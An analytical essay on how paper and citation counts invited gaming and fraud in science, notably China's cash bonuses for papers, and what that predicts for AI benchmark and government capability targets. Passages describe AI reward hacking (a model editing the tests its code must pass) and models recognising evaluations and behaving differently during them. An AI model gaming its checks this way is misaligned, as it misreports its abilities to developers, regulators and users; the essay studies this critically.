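# How National Science Metrics Produced Fraud, and What That Predicts for AI Capability Targets

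## Research indicators, AI targets and how both can be gamed

Research indicators are numbers used as proxies for the quality or influence of scientific work, which nobody can observe directly. The best known are counts of papers and of citations, which are references from one paper to another. Librarians and sociologists first used these counts to navigate the literature. Governments and universities later began rewarding high counts with jobs, promotions, grants and, in some countries, cash for each paper. Large-scale gaming and fraud followed in several countries. Governments now also set numerical goals for artificial intelligence, and AI companies compete on test scores. AI systems have become far more capable, and the scores reflect much of that improvement, but it is unclear how far anyone can trust a score once money or rank depends on it.

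An *indicator* is a number that people use to represent something harder to observe. It becomes a *target* when someone ties money, promotion, rank or survival to reaching a certain level. *Gaming* means raising the indicator without raising what it represents, whether or not that breaks a rule. *Fraud* is gaming by deception.

### How a paper comes to count

For most official purposes, a paper counts if it appears in a journal that a commercial database covers. Eugene Garfield launched the Science Citation Index in 1964 through a private company, the Institute for Scientific Information. *Excessive use, ill use and misuse of Bibliometrics* (Karandikar, 2026) reports that the index went online in 1997 and that Thomson Reuters sold it in 2016, along with related products, for $3.55 billion. Clarivate now owns the index, which is part of a larger database, Web of Science. The publisher Elsevier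 runs the main rival, Scopus.

The two databases work in much the same way. The owner decides which journals to admit, and the database takes in the papers those journals publish and their reference lists. It counts citations by matching the references to papers. A university that requires papers in indexed journals can therefore check whether a paper qualifies by looking up the journal, without opening the paper.

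Journals get a number of their own, the impact factor. Garfield and a colleague, Irving Sher, devised it to help choose more journals for the index, according to Clarivate's *Journal Citation Reports Reference Guide* (2026). For 2024 the calculation is:

impact factor = (citations in 2024 to anything the journal published in 2022 and 2023) ÷ (articles and reviews it published in 2022 and 2023)

A journal with 100 articles and reviews and 250 citations has an impact factor of 2.5. If 30 of those citations are to editorials, they count in the numerator, but the editorials themselves aren't counted in the denominator. Clarivate acknowledges in its help page *Journal Impact Factor (JIF)* that the result isn't a strict average.

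Biagioli and Lippman, in *Metrics and the New Ecologies of Academic Misconduct*, compare a journal's impact factor to the face value on a coin. A new paper has no citations by which to measure its influence, yet it immediately takes on its journal's impact factor, which is based on citations to other people's older papers. The author can use that number to get a job, and the university that hires the author can use it to improve its ranking. In December 2012, scientists at a cell biology meeting drew up the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which asks universities and funders to stop judging individual papers by their journals. Thousands of organisations have endorsed it, but Karandikar complains that reliance on the numbers has kept growing.

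The h-index measures a researcher's citations, roughly as the impact factor measures a journal's. The physicist Hirsch proposed it in 2005 in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*. A scientist has index h if h of their papers have at least h citations each and the rest have no more than h. A researcher with seven papers may therefore be able to raise her index by citing them in new ones.

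| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations at the start | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| After one self-citation, to E | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| After five, to D, E and F | 12 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 6 |

At the start, six of her papers have at least four citations, but only four have five or more, so her h-index is 4. One self-citation to a paper with exactly four citations raises it to 5. Five self-citations in total, which she can fit into two new papers, raise it to 6. Her total citations have then increased by 12% and her h-index by 50%.

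Hirsch argued that self-citation raises h much less than it raises total citations, because citing a paper far above or far below the threshold does not change h. This holds for self-citations that fall at random, but he also noted that anyone trying to raise h would cite the papers just below the threshold. The article that introduced h also gave values that could serve as targets, suggesting about 10 to 12 as typical for tenure at a major American research university and about 18 for a full professorship. It warned against relying on any single number in life-changing decisions.

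Several global university rankings count citations to a university's staff, and others add things like class size and admissions. Biagioli and Lippman recount how Northeastern University in Boston worked out which components of the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking it needed to improve on and rose from 162nd in 1996 to 44th in 2018. Some of that climb may well reflect a better university, but the ranking can't show how much.

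### How a model gets its score

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. It might contain 200 questions with known answers, or 200 programming tasks, each with tests the code has to pass. A script gives each task to the model and marks the reply. A model that solves 120 of the 200 tasks scores 60%.

A model's score depends heavily on test conditions such as the wording of the instructions, the tools the model may use, how long it may work, and how many attempts it gets. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt. With one attempt, it scores 0.3 of a point on average. With five attempts at the same task, and credit if any of them works, the same model averages 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83. Two scores are comparable only if the testers ran both models under the same conditions, and finding out whether they did often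 takes some investigation.

A *leaderboard* ranks models by their scores on one or more benchmarks. Some leaderboards use votes instead. People see two anonymous answers and pick the better one, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the wins and losses into a ranking. Either kind of ranking is less certain than it looks. On 200 questions, a score of 60% has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points, so a model that leads another by one point may just have happened to get questions that suited it.

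Scores can also rise for reasons that have little to do with general ability. *Contamination* means that benchmark questions or answers are present in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because developers train models on enormous amounts of web text and many benchmarks are on the web. *Benchmark tuning*, or "benchmaxxing" in industry slang, means deliberately training or selecting a model to do well on one particular benchmark. The usual defence against both is a *held-out test*, which the testers keep secret from the developers whose models they measure. In *reward hacking*, the model itself earns a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the intended task, for instance by editing the tests that its code was supposed to pass.

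### What governments count when they set AI targets

Government AI targets fall into four kinds, depending on what they measure. Input targets cover resources such as public money, computing power or trained graduates. Output targets cover papers, patents, companies or the size of the AI industry. Adoption targets set the share of firms, officials or households that should be using AI by some date. Performance targets set a level that a model has to reach, usually relative to someone else's model. South Korea, for example, aims for 95% of the performance of the leading models.

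AI targets fail in different ways. An auditor can count the chips in a data centre, but the chips may be idle. A patent office can count AI patents without knowing whether anyone wants the inventions. The results of a survey of AI use depend on whether a firm that opened a chatbot once counts as a user.

A performance target is closest to what a government presumably cares about, but it has every weakness of the benchmark it uses. If the leading model scores 98 on an easy benchmark and a domestic model scores 94, the domestic model is at 96% of the leader. On a harder benchmark, the same two models might score 40 and 20, which would put the domestic model at 50%. The choice of benchmark therefore determines much of the result before any model is trained.

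### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Writers on gamed metrics often cite two "laws" from the 1970s and treat them as one, but the two are worth distinguishing.

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, came up with Goodhart's law in 1975, when central banks had begun to steer by the money supply. Each bank picked the measure of money that had so far tracked national income, and hence inflation, most steadily. Many of those relationships then broke down, partly because of the oil shock and other upheavals. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for whichever measure a bank had chosen as its target. His law states that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it more or less as a joke, and says it rested on limited observation. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) adds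 that the law concerns genuine regularities that hold only under the institutions in place when the data were collected, not coincidences that were never real.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell warned that the more people use a social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). Both effects appeared in American police work in the 1960s. Where officials judged a department by its clearance rate, the share of crimes it solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more old burglaries, some of which he may not have committed. These confessions raised the clearance rate but made the outcomes less just.

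Goodhart's law is about prediction. When an authority relies on a statistical relationship, people adjust and the relationship breaks down, perhaps without anyone cheating. Campbell's law is about people with something at stake who tamper with a number and damage the work in the process. It also predicts that more weight on the indicator will bring more corruption, which researchers can test by comparing large rewards with small ones. The well-known slogan "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" is a later restatement by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern that leaves out this distinction between the two laws.

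It also leaves out Goodhart's point that authorities who set a target want to show that they met it, and may hesitate to intervene when they notice someone manipulating the outcome. This seems at least as relevant to a ministry with an AI target as anything a company does.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways an indicator can fail to track its goal. The simplest requires no bad behaviour. If the indicator M equals the goal G plus noise, picking the highest M favours both high G and lucky noise. When G and the noise follow bell curves of the same width, a candidate 3 points above average on M is, on average, only 1.5 points above average on G. The top scores on any leaderboard will include some of this luck.

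An indicator can also fail at extreme values, where the old relationship no longer holds. The number of papers may reflect diligence among people who publish three a year. It reflected fabrication in the case of Robert Slutsky, a San Diego cardiologist who at one point published an article every ten days and was found in 1986 to have reported imaginary experiments. The authority's own intervention can also break the link, as when a teacher drills pupils in exam technique and their marks come to depend less on their knowledge of the subject. The fourth way is adversarial, where someone with different aims manipulates the indicator. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law in this category.

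### Honest effort, gaming and fraud

Sometimes an indicator rises because what it measures has improved. For example, a laboratory runs a careful experiment, and other researchers build on it and cite it. Indicators do reflect good work, at least before anyone aims at them. Among the physics Nobel laureates of the previous twenty years whom Hirsch could identify in the database, 84% had an h-index of 30 or more. The equivalent in AI is a company that finds a better training method and then scores higher on tests it has never seen.

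A researcher can game a publication count within the rules by splitting one study into four thin papers. Every paper is true, but the study is counted four times. Similarly, an AI company can train a model on thousands of practice problems in the style of one benchmark and openly report the higher score.

Fraud depends on someone believing something false. Some authors have recommended reviewers to a journal and supplied email addresses they secretly controlled, so they reviewed their own papers. Biagioli and Lippman, drawing on the website Retraction Watch, count more than six hundred papers with rigged reviews. An AI company also commits fraud if it copies another firm's model and tells a government that it built its own from scratch.

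Some cases are harder to classify. From 2009 the editors of eight Brazilian journals agreed to run articles containing hundreds of references to one another's journals. One editor blamed the education ministry's agency, which rated graduate programmes partly by the impact factors of the journals their students published in, and so drove good papers away from local journals. The arrangement was probably fraud by the test of deception, because anyone reading an impact factor assumes that authors chose their own references. But the articles and references were real, nobody invented any data, and the official American definition of research misconduct (fabrication, falsification and plagiarism) doesn't obviously cover it.

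A schools experiment in Texarkana was even closer to the AI case. The organisers paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. They defended this by saying that the contract defined the goal as a higher score on that test. Most people found this scandalous, but they disagreed about whether tutoring pupils on similar questions from other tests would have been acceptable. That disagreement is much like the current argument over benchmark tuning.

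In a chapter of Biagioli and Lippman's collection, James Griesemer, who writes on the philosophy of science, objects to using moral language about gaming metrics. Once an institution turns a metric into a standard, he argues, producing the metric becomes the job and research a side effect, so the people accused of gaming are doing what the new system requires. This argument is reasonable for the thin papers but much less convincing for the fake reviewers, since no university asked for those and the scheme worked only as long as the journals didn't know. Reward hacking doesn't fit neatly into this distinction, because a model can exploit a scoring rule without any person intending it, though a company can be guilty of publishing the score once it knows about the exploit.

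### What a retraction count measures

A *retraction* is a journal's formal withdrawal of a paper it has published. Counts of retractions are the easiest evidence of fraud to find, and they are themselves an indicator. For a paper to join the count, somebody has to notice a problem and the journal has to act. Roughly:

retractions = (fraudulent papers × share that someone detects × share of those that journals withdraw) + withdrawals for honest error

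Two countries could each produce 1,000 fraudulent papers and have journals that retract every one detected. If critics detected 10% in one country and 40% in the other, the countries would have 100 and 400 retractions, and the one with more vigilant critics would appear to have four times as much fraud.

New detection tools produce the same effect over time. Three students at MIT wrote SCIgen, a program that generates nonsense papers, to embarrass conferences that would accept anything. Other people began submitting its output as real research. The computer scientist Cyril Labbé then wrote software to spot such papers, and the publishers Springer and the IEEE withdrew more than 120 of them. Withdrawals jumped because of Labbé's program, regardless of when the papers were published.

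Penalties for journals also depend partly on detection methods. Thomson Reuters caught members of the Brazilian ring in 2013, once it had an algorithm that looked for bursts of citations from one journal to another. According to Retraction Watch (2025), Clarivate withheld the impact factors of four journals in 2023 and seventeen in 2024. The increase does not necessarily mean that dishonesty among journals rose as much.

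Retraction notices don't always make clear whether a paper was fraudulent or just mistaken, because many are short and vague. Biagioli and Lippman report that one researcher who studies misconduct wrote to a journal to ask the reason for such a notice and was told it was "none of your damn business".

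## Three views of what the science record predicts for AI

Few people dispute that researchers gamed paper and citation counts on a large scale. They disagree about why it happened, and therefore about what it predicts for AI. On the *incentive view*, attaching rewards to a number is enough to make it unreliable, so AI targets will become unreliable too. On the *checking view*, fraud spread because journals and universities barely checked what they were rewarding, and AI ability is easier to check than a paper. On the *adaptation view*, AI is more exposed than science because a model, unlike a paper, can adapt to the way people measure it.

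### The incentive view

The usual explanation of misconduct used to be "publish or perish". Biagioli and Lippman argue that this is merging with "impact or perish", which leads to different offences. A researcher who needs more papers might invent data, while one who needs more impact can instead tamper with the reviews, the citations or the journal's impact factor. They also claim that metrics make some offences possible as well as tempting, since a citation ring would be pointless if no institution counted citations. Reforming a metric therefore doesn't end the gaming, because each new or adjusted version can be manipulated in new ways. Companies with names like Universal Impact Factor even sell fake impact factors. Biagioli and Lippman are writing about universities, but the same reasoning predicts that every new AI leaderboard will be gamed in its own way.

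Edwards and Roy (2017), in *Academic Research in the 21st Century*, argue that competition for funding, performance metrics and a changing business model for universities have made academic incentives steadily more perverse over fifty years. They drew up a table of the incentives' intended and actual effects. As Chemistry World's *Perverse incentives hurt science* summarises it, rewarding researchers for the number of their papers lowers standards without improving productivity, and rewarding citations leads to self-citation and to referees who demand citations. Edwards and Roy fear a tipping point at which so many scientists are untrustworthy that science becomes corrupt and the public stops believing it, "risking a new dark age". The dark age is speculation, but the tipping point is a more serious idea, and some mathematical models of science have one.

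Standards can also fall without any dishonesty. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats. Each lab tests hypotheses, one in ten of which is true, and can publish a new finding only if the result is positive. Labs that put more effort into each study get fewer false positives but finish fewer studies. Old labs close, and the labs with the most publishing success tend to found the new ones, which copy their methods with small random changes.

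A careful lab, at the starting level of effort, detects 80% of true effects and mistakes 5% of false hypotheses for true ones. A careless lab, at minimum effort, also detects 80% of true effects but mistakes 67% of false hypotheses for true ones, and it works faster. With these settings, the careless lab publishes nearly nine times as many papers, and about 88% of its findings are false, against 36% for the careful lab. Over many generations, careless methods take over.

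Smaldino and McElreath then had the simulated labs repeat one another's studies, and penalized a lab 100 times the value of a paper whenever one of its findings failed to replicate. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, only more slowly. Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation and found a coding error. In the corrected version, labs do almost nothing but careless replications for a time before returning to careless new research. Smaldino and McElreath confirmed in a 2023 correction that the main conclusion still holds.

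Their evidence from real research is suggestive, though they don't call it conclusive. Methodologists have urged behavioural scientists since 1962 to run studies large enough to detect the effects they are studying. Yet in 44 reviews of the literature published between 1960 and 2011, the average chance of detecting a small effect was 24%, and it didn't improve over time. Something similar could happen inside an AI company without anyone setting out to cheat. If the teams with the highest scores get the computing power and the promotions, other teams will copy their methods, including any that raise the score without improving capability.

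Thomas and Uminsky (2020) themselves apply the argument to AI in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*. They write that metrics "can, and will, be gamed", and some of their examples come from government targets. They quote a saying that a wise Soviet factory director would fulfil the plan by 105% but never by 125%. A director who did too well could expect a harder plan the next year. In England in the 2000s, some hospitals responded to targets for emergency waiting times by cancelling operations to free up staff, keeping patients in queues of ambulances, and putting stretchers in hallways and counting them as beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen in that time.

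Thomas and Uminsky think AI makes the problem worse because neural networks are trained to reduce a numerical measure of error, so the measure is the target by definition. They are right about training, but the error that developers minimise is usually a different number from the benchmark score that a minister or a customer sees. That score can still be informative if developers keep the benchmark out of training. Commercial pressure is perhaps a better reason to worry. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a research review, reports that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. It also cites work describing benchmarks as a way for companies to market their technology.

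### The checking view

Retractions have increased, and pressure to publish is only one possible reason. *NSF Fellows’ perceptions about incentives, research misconduct, and scientific integrity*, a survey of American researchers, notes that others have pointed to misconduct policies, academic culture and career stage. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research misconduct, has argued for these explanations over pressure to publish. On this view, if a university pays for papers without reading them, the problem is mainly that it doesn't read them.

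Even in theory, pressure to publish doesn't have to ruin research. *The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2020) adapts Smaldino and McElreath's model so that effort also helps a lab choose better hypotheses. In the main example, 1% of a lab's hypotheses are true if it makes no effort, and the share approaches 25% as effort increases. A lab that reduces its effort slightly therefore tests worse hypotheses. As long as it still tests them fairly well, it gets fewer positive results and publishes less, so more careful labs can outcompete it. If every lab gets the better hypotheses regardless of effort, standards collapse as they do in the original model, because effort no longer helps a lab publish more.

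Their model has two stable states, one careful and one careless, and a field's starting point determines where it ends up. In the main example, the careful state exists only if diligent testing can get the false-positive rate down to about 8%. When labs devote just 1% of their work to replication, good science can survive at higher false-positive rates. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) concludes that these reforms can slow the decline.

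In machine learning, the best evidence for the checking view is that benchmarks have worked. In his essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt lists the standard complaints against them, including Goodhart's law, and agrees with all of them. According to statistical theory, researchers should have kept their test questions locked away, but they put them on the internet and competed on them for years. Hardt writes that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did". ImageNet, a benchmark for recognising what is in a photograph, supported real improvements for nearly a decade under intense competition, and its ranking of models largely held up on other data.

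*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives an even stronger example of how competing for a score can build real capacity. A benchmark drove the work on predicting protein structures that won John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

This view extends Fanelli's and Hardt's arguments to AI targets, though neither of them has taken it. Checking a paper properly means repeating the experiment, which can take a year and earn little credit. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that researchers replicate less than 1% of psychological research. A tester can check a claim about a model by writing some new questions and running the model on them, often within a day. Code either passes its tests or fails them. Customers also soon notice if a model that tops a leaderboard can't do their work. If this is right, AI targets should mostly produce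 real ability, and gaming should be worst where outsiders can't rerun the test.

There are good reasons to doubt that checking will stay this easy. To check a score, a tester needs the same model that earned it, and the company decides who gets access. Outsiders usually don't know what the model was trained on either, so, as Hardt says, a worse model may score higher because it was trained for the test. He also warns that researchers are running out of ways to test models as the models surpass the people evaluating them. Researchers can use one model to judge another, but such judges are biased in their own favour. When the judge is no better than the model it is judging, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of correct answers supplied by people would.

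### The adaptation view

Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, think AI lacks the obstacles that limit gaming in schools and laboratories. A teacher who wants to teach to the test has to find out what it rewards, work out how to prepare pupils for it, and get them to cooperate. This takes time and often fails, partly because people ignore even obvious ways to improve their scores. With AI, they write, "nothing stands between evaluation and the model’s adaptation to game it".

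Gasser and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal of 2015. Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI company could program a similar deception, but Gasser and colleagues argue that a model can also optimise for test conditions without anyone telling it to. They point to evidence that leading models can recognise when someone is evaluating them.

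Gasser and colleagues conclude that every fixed test will decay. They support harder questions, secret test sets and frequent updates, but expect these only to delay the decay. They want benchmarks to expire unless somebody revalidates them, and oversight bodies to watch for signs of decay, such as scores that suddenly reach the maximum or benchmark gains without matching gains in use.

Gasser and colleagues seem to overstate part of their case when they write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation during the evaluation itself. Answering test questions doesn't normally change a finished model's weights (the numbers set during training), so if the developers never see the questions or train on the results, the test can't directly influence the model. Indirect influence is still possible. Developers can train a model on thousands of similar tasks, from which it may learn tricks that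 work on tests in general. A model that recognises a test can also behave differently during it, without any retraining. Both would weaken held-out tests, on which the checking view depends. Neither shows that benchmarks inevitably decay, or that they decay too fast to be useful in the meantime. Gasser and colleagues also accept that some of the gains on contaminated benchmarks were genuine.

### Paying for part of a job

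Economists have a standard way of analysing rewards that cover only part of what an employer wants. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked why so many people earn a fixed wage when economic theory implied that employers should pay for results. They argued that most jobs include several tasks, only some of which employers can measure, and that a bonus for the measured tasks takes effort away from the rest.

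Their main example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Both could be right, and the best bonus depends on how much of the other teaching gets displaced. If the school can measure basic-skills teaching perfectly and the other teaching not at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to:

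best bonus = value of one more unit of measured work − (value of a unit of unmeasured work × units displaced)

Suppose another unit of basic-skills teaching is worth 10 and displaces half a unit of other teaching, which is worth 12 per unit. The best bonus is then 10 − 6 = 4. If the extra unit displaces a whole unit of other teaching, the result is 10 − 12 = −2, and the school would do better to pay no bonus. If the two kinds of teaching make each other easier, more basic-skills teaching increases the other kind, and the best bonus is more than 10.

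They also describe a more extreme case. A homeowner wants a builder to finish on time and to work with care, but only timeliness is easy to measure. Careless work is worthless to her. The builder is willing to put in a certain amount of effort for a flat fee and doesn't mind how he divides it. If she adds any bonus for finishing on time, he puts all his effort into that and she gets nothing of value, so she should pay only the flat fee.

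The effect of AI benchmark targets therefore depends a lot on whether work to raise scores supports other work or displaces it. A company that raises its mathematics score by improving a model's reasoning will probably improve the model in other areas too, while spending the same money on practice questions in the style of the benchmark probably won't have that effect.

### A toy model of real work and gaming

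Holmstrom and Milgrom are mostly concerned with neglected tasks, and mention only briefly that people may manipulate the measure itself. A simple model can focus on the manipulation. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers. A laboratory or AI company does an amount q of real work and an amount g of gaming, and gets

score = q + kg

where k is how easily gaming passes the checks. If k is 0, gaming adds nothing to the score. If k is 2, a unit of gaming adds twice as much as a unit of real work. The company earns a reward of w per point, and the two activities cost it q²/2 and g²/2, so each additional unit costs more than the last. It therefore maximises

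w(q + kg) − q²/2 − g²/2

One more unit of real work earns w and costs q, so the company stops at q = w. One more unit of gaming earns kw and costs g, so it stops at g = kw. The score is w + k²w, and the share of it that comes from real work is

w ÷ (w + k²w) = 1/(1 + k²)

| Reward (w) | Ease of gaming (k) | Real work (q) | Gaming (g) | Score | Real share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 80% |
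| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 80% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20% |

Doubling the reward doubles both real work and gaming, so a government that raises rewards can correctly point to more good research while its critics correctly point to more gaming. The share of real work depends only on k. With the reward fixed at 1, raising k from 0.5 to 2 quadruples the score without adding any real work.

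The model also implies a best level of reward. If a unit of real work is worth 1 to society and gaming is pure waste, the net benefit is w − w²(1 + k²)/2, which is highest at w = 1/(1 + k²). The best reward is 0.8 when k is 0.5, and 0.2 when k is 2. In this version of the model, weaker checks lower the best reward but never reduce it to zero.

The result is much harsher if real work and gaming compete for the same hours. Suppose the cost is (q + g)²/2. The next hour then costs the same whether the company spends it on real work or gaming, but it brings in w from real work and kw from gaming. The company therefore does no gaming while k is below 1, but switches entirely to gaming once k is above 1, with q = 0 and g = kw. At k = 1.1 the score is 1.21w, compared with w if the company did only real work. The score would rise 21% as the real work disappeared, and a bigger reward would only increase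 gaming.

Most cases are probably somewhere in between. A scientist who buys a manuscript from a paper mill spends money rather than research time, so the purchase takes little away from her research. But a small AI team that spends its computing budget on training with practice questions can't use that budget for anything else.

*The scientific game*, an essay on research incentives, argues that competition increases useful effort up to a critical point, beyond which scientists turn to maximising metrics. In the toy model, by contrast, the switch depends on how easy gaming is, not on the size of the reward. But gaming may also have a fixed cost, such as overcoming one's scruples or finding a seller. When the costs are separate, gaming brings in a profit of k²w²/2 before the fixed cost, so it starts only once the reward is large enough for that profit to exceed the fixed cost.

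The model also treats k as constant, though gaming can weaken the checks. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this for AI-assisted science. Authors choose between papers designed to get accepted and riskier exploratory work, while reviewers choose between careful assessment and judging by superficial signs. If AI makes the designed papers easier to produce, reviewers may have more to read and start to skim, which rewards designed papers even more. As in Stewart and Plotkin's model, there can be two stable states. In the bad one, reviewers have so much to read that they gain little from reading carefully, and because they skim, authors gain little from exploring. Audits and rewards for careful reviewing can move the field out of this state, and may only be needed temporarily if they move it far enough. Liu and colleagues warn of this mechanism but don't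 forecast how likely it is.

### When fraud pays

Fraud is more of a yes-or-no decision, with a risk of getting caught. For someone who cares only about the average payoff, it is worthwhile if

gain > price of faking + (chance of detection × penalty)

Suppose a paper earns its author $10,000, a fake costs $2,000, and getting caught costs $50,000. Fraud is profitable if the chance of detection is below 16%. Halving the reward would lower that threshold to 6%, doubling the penalty would lower it to 8%, and software that made the fake free would raise it to 20%. The incentive view is about the gain from fraud, and the checking view is about detection and penalties. A large penalty achieves little if nobody checks for fraud, and an institution that benefits from a high score has a reason not to check carefully.

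Smaldino and McElreath's simulation suggests that this condition can mislead when applied to a whole field, because it describes the average result of cheating, while careers depend on coming out near the top. In the simulation, the most successful of ten randomly chosen labs founds the next one. Cutting corners can spread even when it hurts labs on average, because a few careless labs escape detection, publish more than everyone else, and pass on their methods. The same could happen in AI if most customers and investment go to the top few models on a leaderboard.

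### Points of fact that divide the views

In the toy model's terms, the incentive view is that a large w is dangerous because nobody can keep k low for long. The checking view is that people can keep k low if they try, especially in AI. The adaptation view is that k rises as models become more capable. Evidence could help settle several of these disagreements.

One test is whether fraud in science increased with the size of the rewards. If it did, even among institutions with similar policies on misconduct, that would favour the incentive view. On the checking view, large rewards do little harm where someone inspects the work. Another test is China's reforms, which banned cash payments for papers and cracked down on fraud. If the two changes were far enough apart, the timing of any improvement could indicate which mattered more.

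Government technology targets can show whether officials who reached a number also got the capacity they wanted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that the answer will depend on how much of the goal the number measures, so chip targets may turn out differently from patent targets.

The most useful evidence about AI companies is how much their models' scores drop on questions that developers have never seen. Large drops would mean that companies can easily game the tests without being caught. If scores drop little or not at all, most of the measured progress is real, whatever the companies' motives.

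The adaptation view also depends on whether models exploit tests without anyone intending it, and whether more capable models do so more often. Its central prediction is wrong if models do this less as they improve. If they do it more and get better at hiding it, even an honest company with an honest tester could publish a misleading score.

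## China's payments for papers and the trade in fake ones

Around 1990, the physics department of Nanjing University began paying its researchers $25 for each paper they published in an indexed journal. By the mid-1990s it was paying between $60 and $120. Nanjing topped the list of Chinese universities by indexed papers for seven years running in the 1990s, and other universities copied both its bonuses and its way of judging researchers. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) was the first systematic study of these bonuses, and it reports that by then every university and research institution in China had its own scheme. The government banned the practice in 2020.

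Universities had reason to pay because they needed a high count of papers in Web of Science for their rankings and funding applications. Officials had used these counts to judge institutions as well as individuals since the 1980s. A lot of money was at stake, because the government was concentrating its support on a small group of universities. The 112 universities in its two programmes for building world-class institutions had, on average, about twelve times the budget of the other 1,124.

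### What a paper was worth

Many universities treated their bonus rules as internal documents, and some kept them confidential to avoid competition from other universities. Quan and colleagues collected 168 policies from 100 universities, issued between 1999 and 2016, by searching university websites and getting a few more documents from staff. They left out the social sciences and humanities. The sample wasn't random. Its ordinary universities published about twice as many international papers as ordinary universities in general, so the figures for that group are the least reliable.

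Payments for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. Of the 168 policies, some of which combined methods, 31 paid the same amount for any indexed paper, 49 used the journal's impact factor, and 99 used bands of journals that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had drawn up from impact factors. Only 15 factored in citations to the paper itself. In 118 policies, only the first author could collect the payment.

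To compare the schemes, Quan and colleagues chose nine journals and worked out what each university would have paid for a paper in each of them. Six of the journals show the pattern:

| Average bonus for one paper | 2008 | 2016 | Top 39 universities, 2016 | Ordinary universities, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* or *Science* | $26,212 | $43,783 | $38,846 | $63,187 |
| *PNAS* | $3,156 | $3,513 | $2,704 | $5,488 |
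| *JASIST* (information science) | $1,737 | $2,488 | $1,465 | $3,902 |
| *PLOS One* | $1,096 | $984 | $401 | $1,661 |
| *LIBRI* (library science) | $650 | $484 | $216 | $642 |

Average payments rose for prestigious journals and fell for minor ones. Zhejiang University paid $900 for a *PLOS One* paper in 2002 and nothing in 2015, while its payment for a *Nature* paper rose from $6,000 to $45,000. Quan and colleagues see this as a shift from quantity to quality. That seems fair for elite universities, although they still mostly judged quality by the journal's impact factor. Some ordinary universities, however, were raising their payments for papers in low-ranked journals. They also had the smallest budgets but paid the most for every journal in the table, so the rewards were highest where researchers probably had the least chance of earning them honestly.

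Professors earned about $8,600 a year on average, and newly hired ones had a basic salary of about $3,100. The average bonus for a *Nature* paper in 2016 was worth five years of an average professor's salary, and the largest bonus was worth about nineteen. Quan and colleagues adjusted the salaries, but not the bonuses, for China's lower prices, so the real gap between them was wider.

A researcher could earn a lot from these bonuses without committing fraud. Between 2004 and 2009, a Professor Gao at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in one journal, *Acta Crystallographica Section E*, and received more than half of all the bonuses his university paid. The papers reported new crystal structures found in his laboratory, which are genuine results, though usually small ones. Quan and colleagues present his case as one where the bonus replaced the goal of research, not as misconduct.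 Gao resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder, who puts all his effort into the part of the job that earns the bonus.

### Promotions, degrees and hospital posts

Cash was probably a smaller reward than career advancement. In *China's Publication Bazaar*, an investigation for *Science*, Hvistendahl (2013) reported that promotion often depended mainly on how many indexed papers a researcher had published in five years. Usually, a paper counted only if the candidate was its first author or its corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal. Some universities required doctoral students to publish at least one indexed paper before graduating.

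Hospitals applied similar rules to doctors, many of whom had little time for research. Their promotion could depend on indexed papers, regardless of how many patients they saw. According to *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (2021), most of the paper mills then known came from China and worked mainly in medicine, because practising doctors needed publications to get promoted.

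One paper could thus earn its author a bonus, count towards a promotion and help with the next grant. It also added to the university's own total, so the university had little reason to look closely at it. Wei Yang (2013), then president of China's main science foundation, wrote in the editorial *Research Integrity in China* that many universities relied so heavily on competitive grants that they had an economic incentive for ethical violations, and that judging merit by numbers could tempt young scientists to cheat.

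Zuo's *Most Chinese scientists write academic papers to get promoted, survey finds* describes a China Association for Science and Technology poll of more than 48,000 researchers. Over 93% named promotion as their major motivation for publishing, and nearly half called the official way of appraising research misleading. Wanting a promotion isn't misconduct, and researchers in other countries might well give similar answers.

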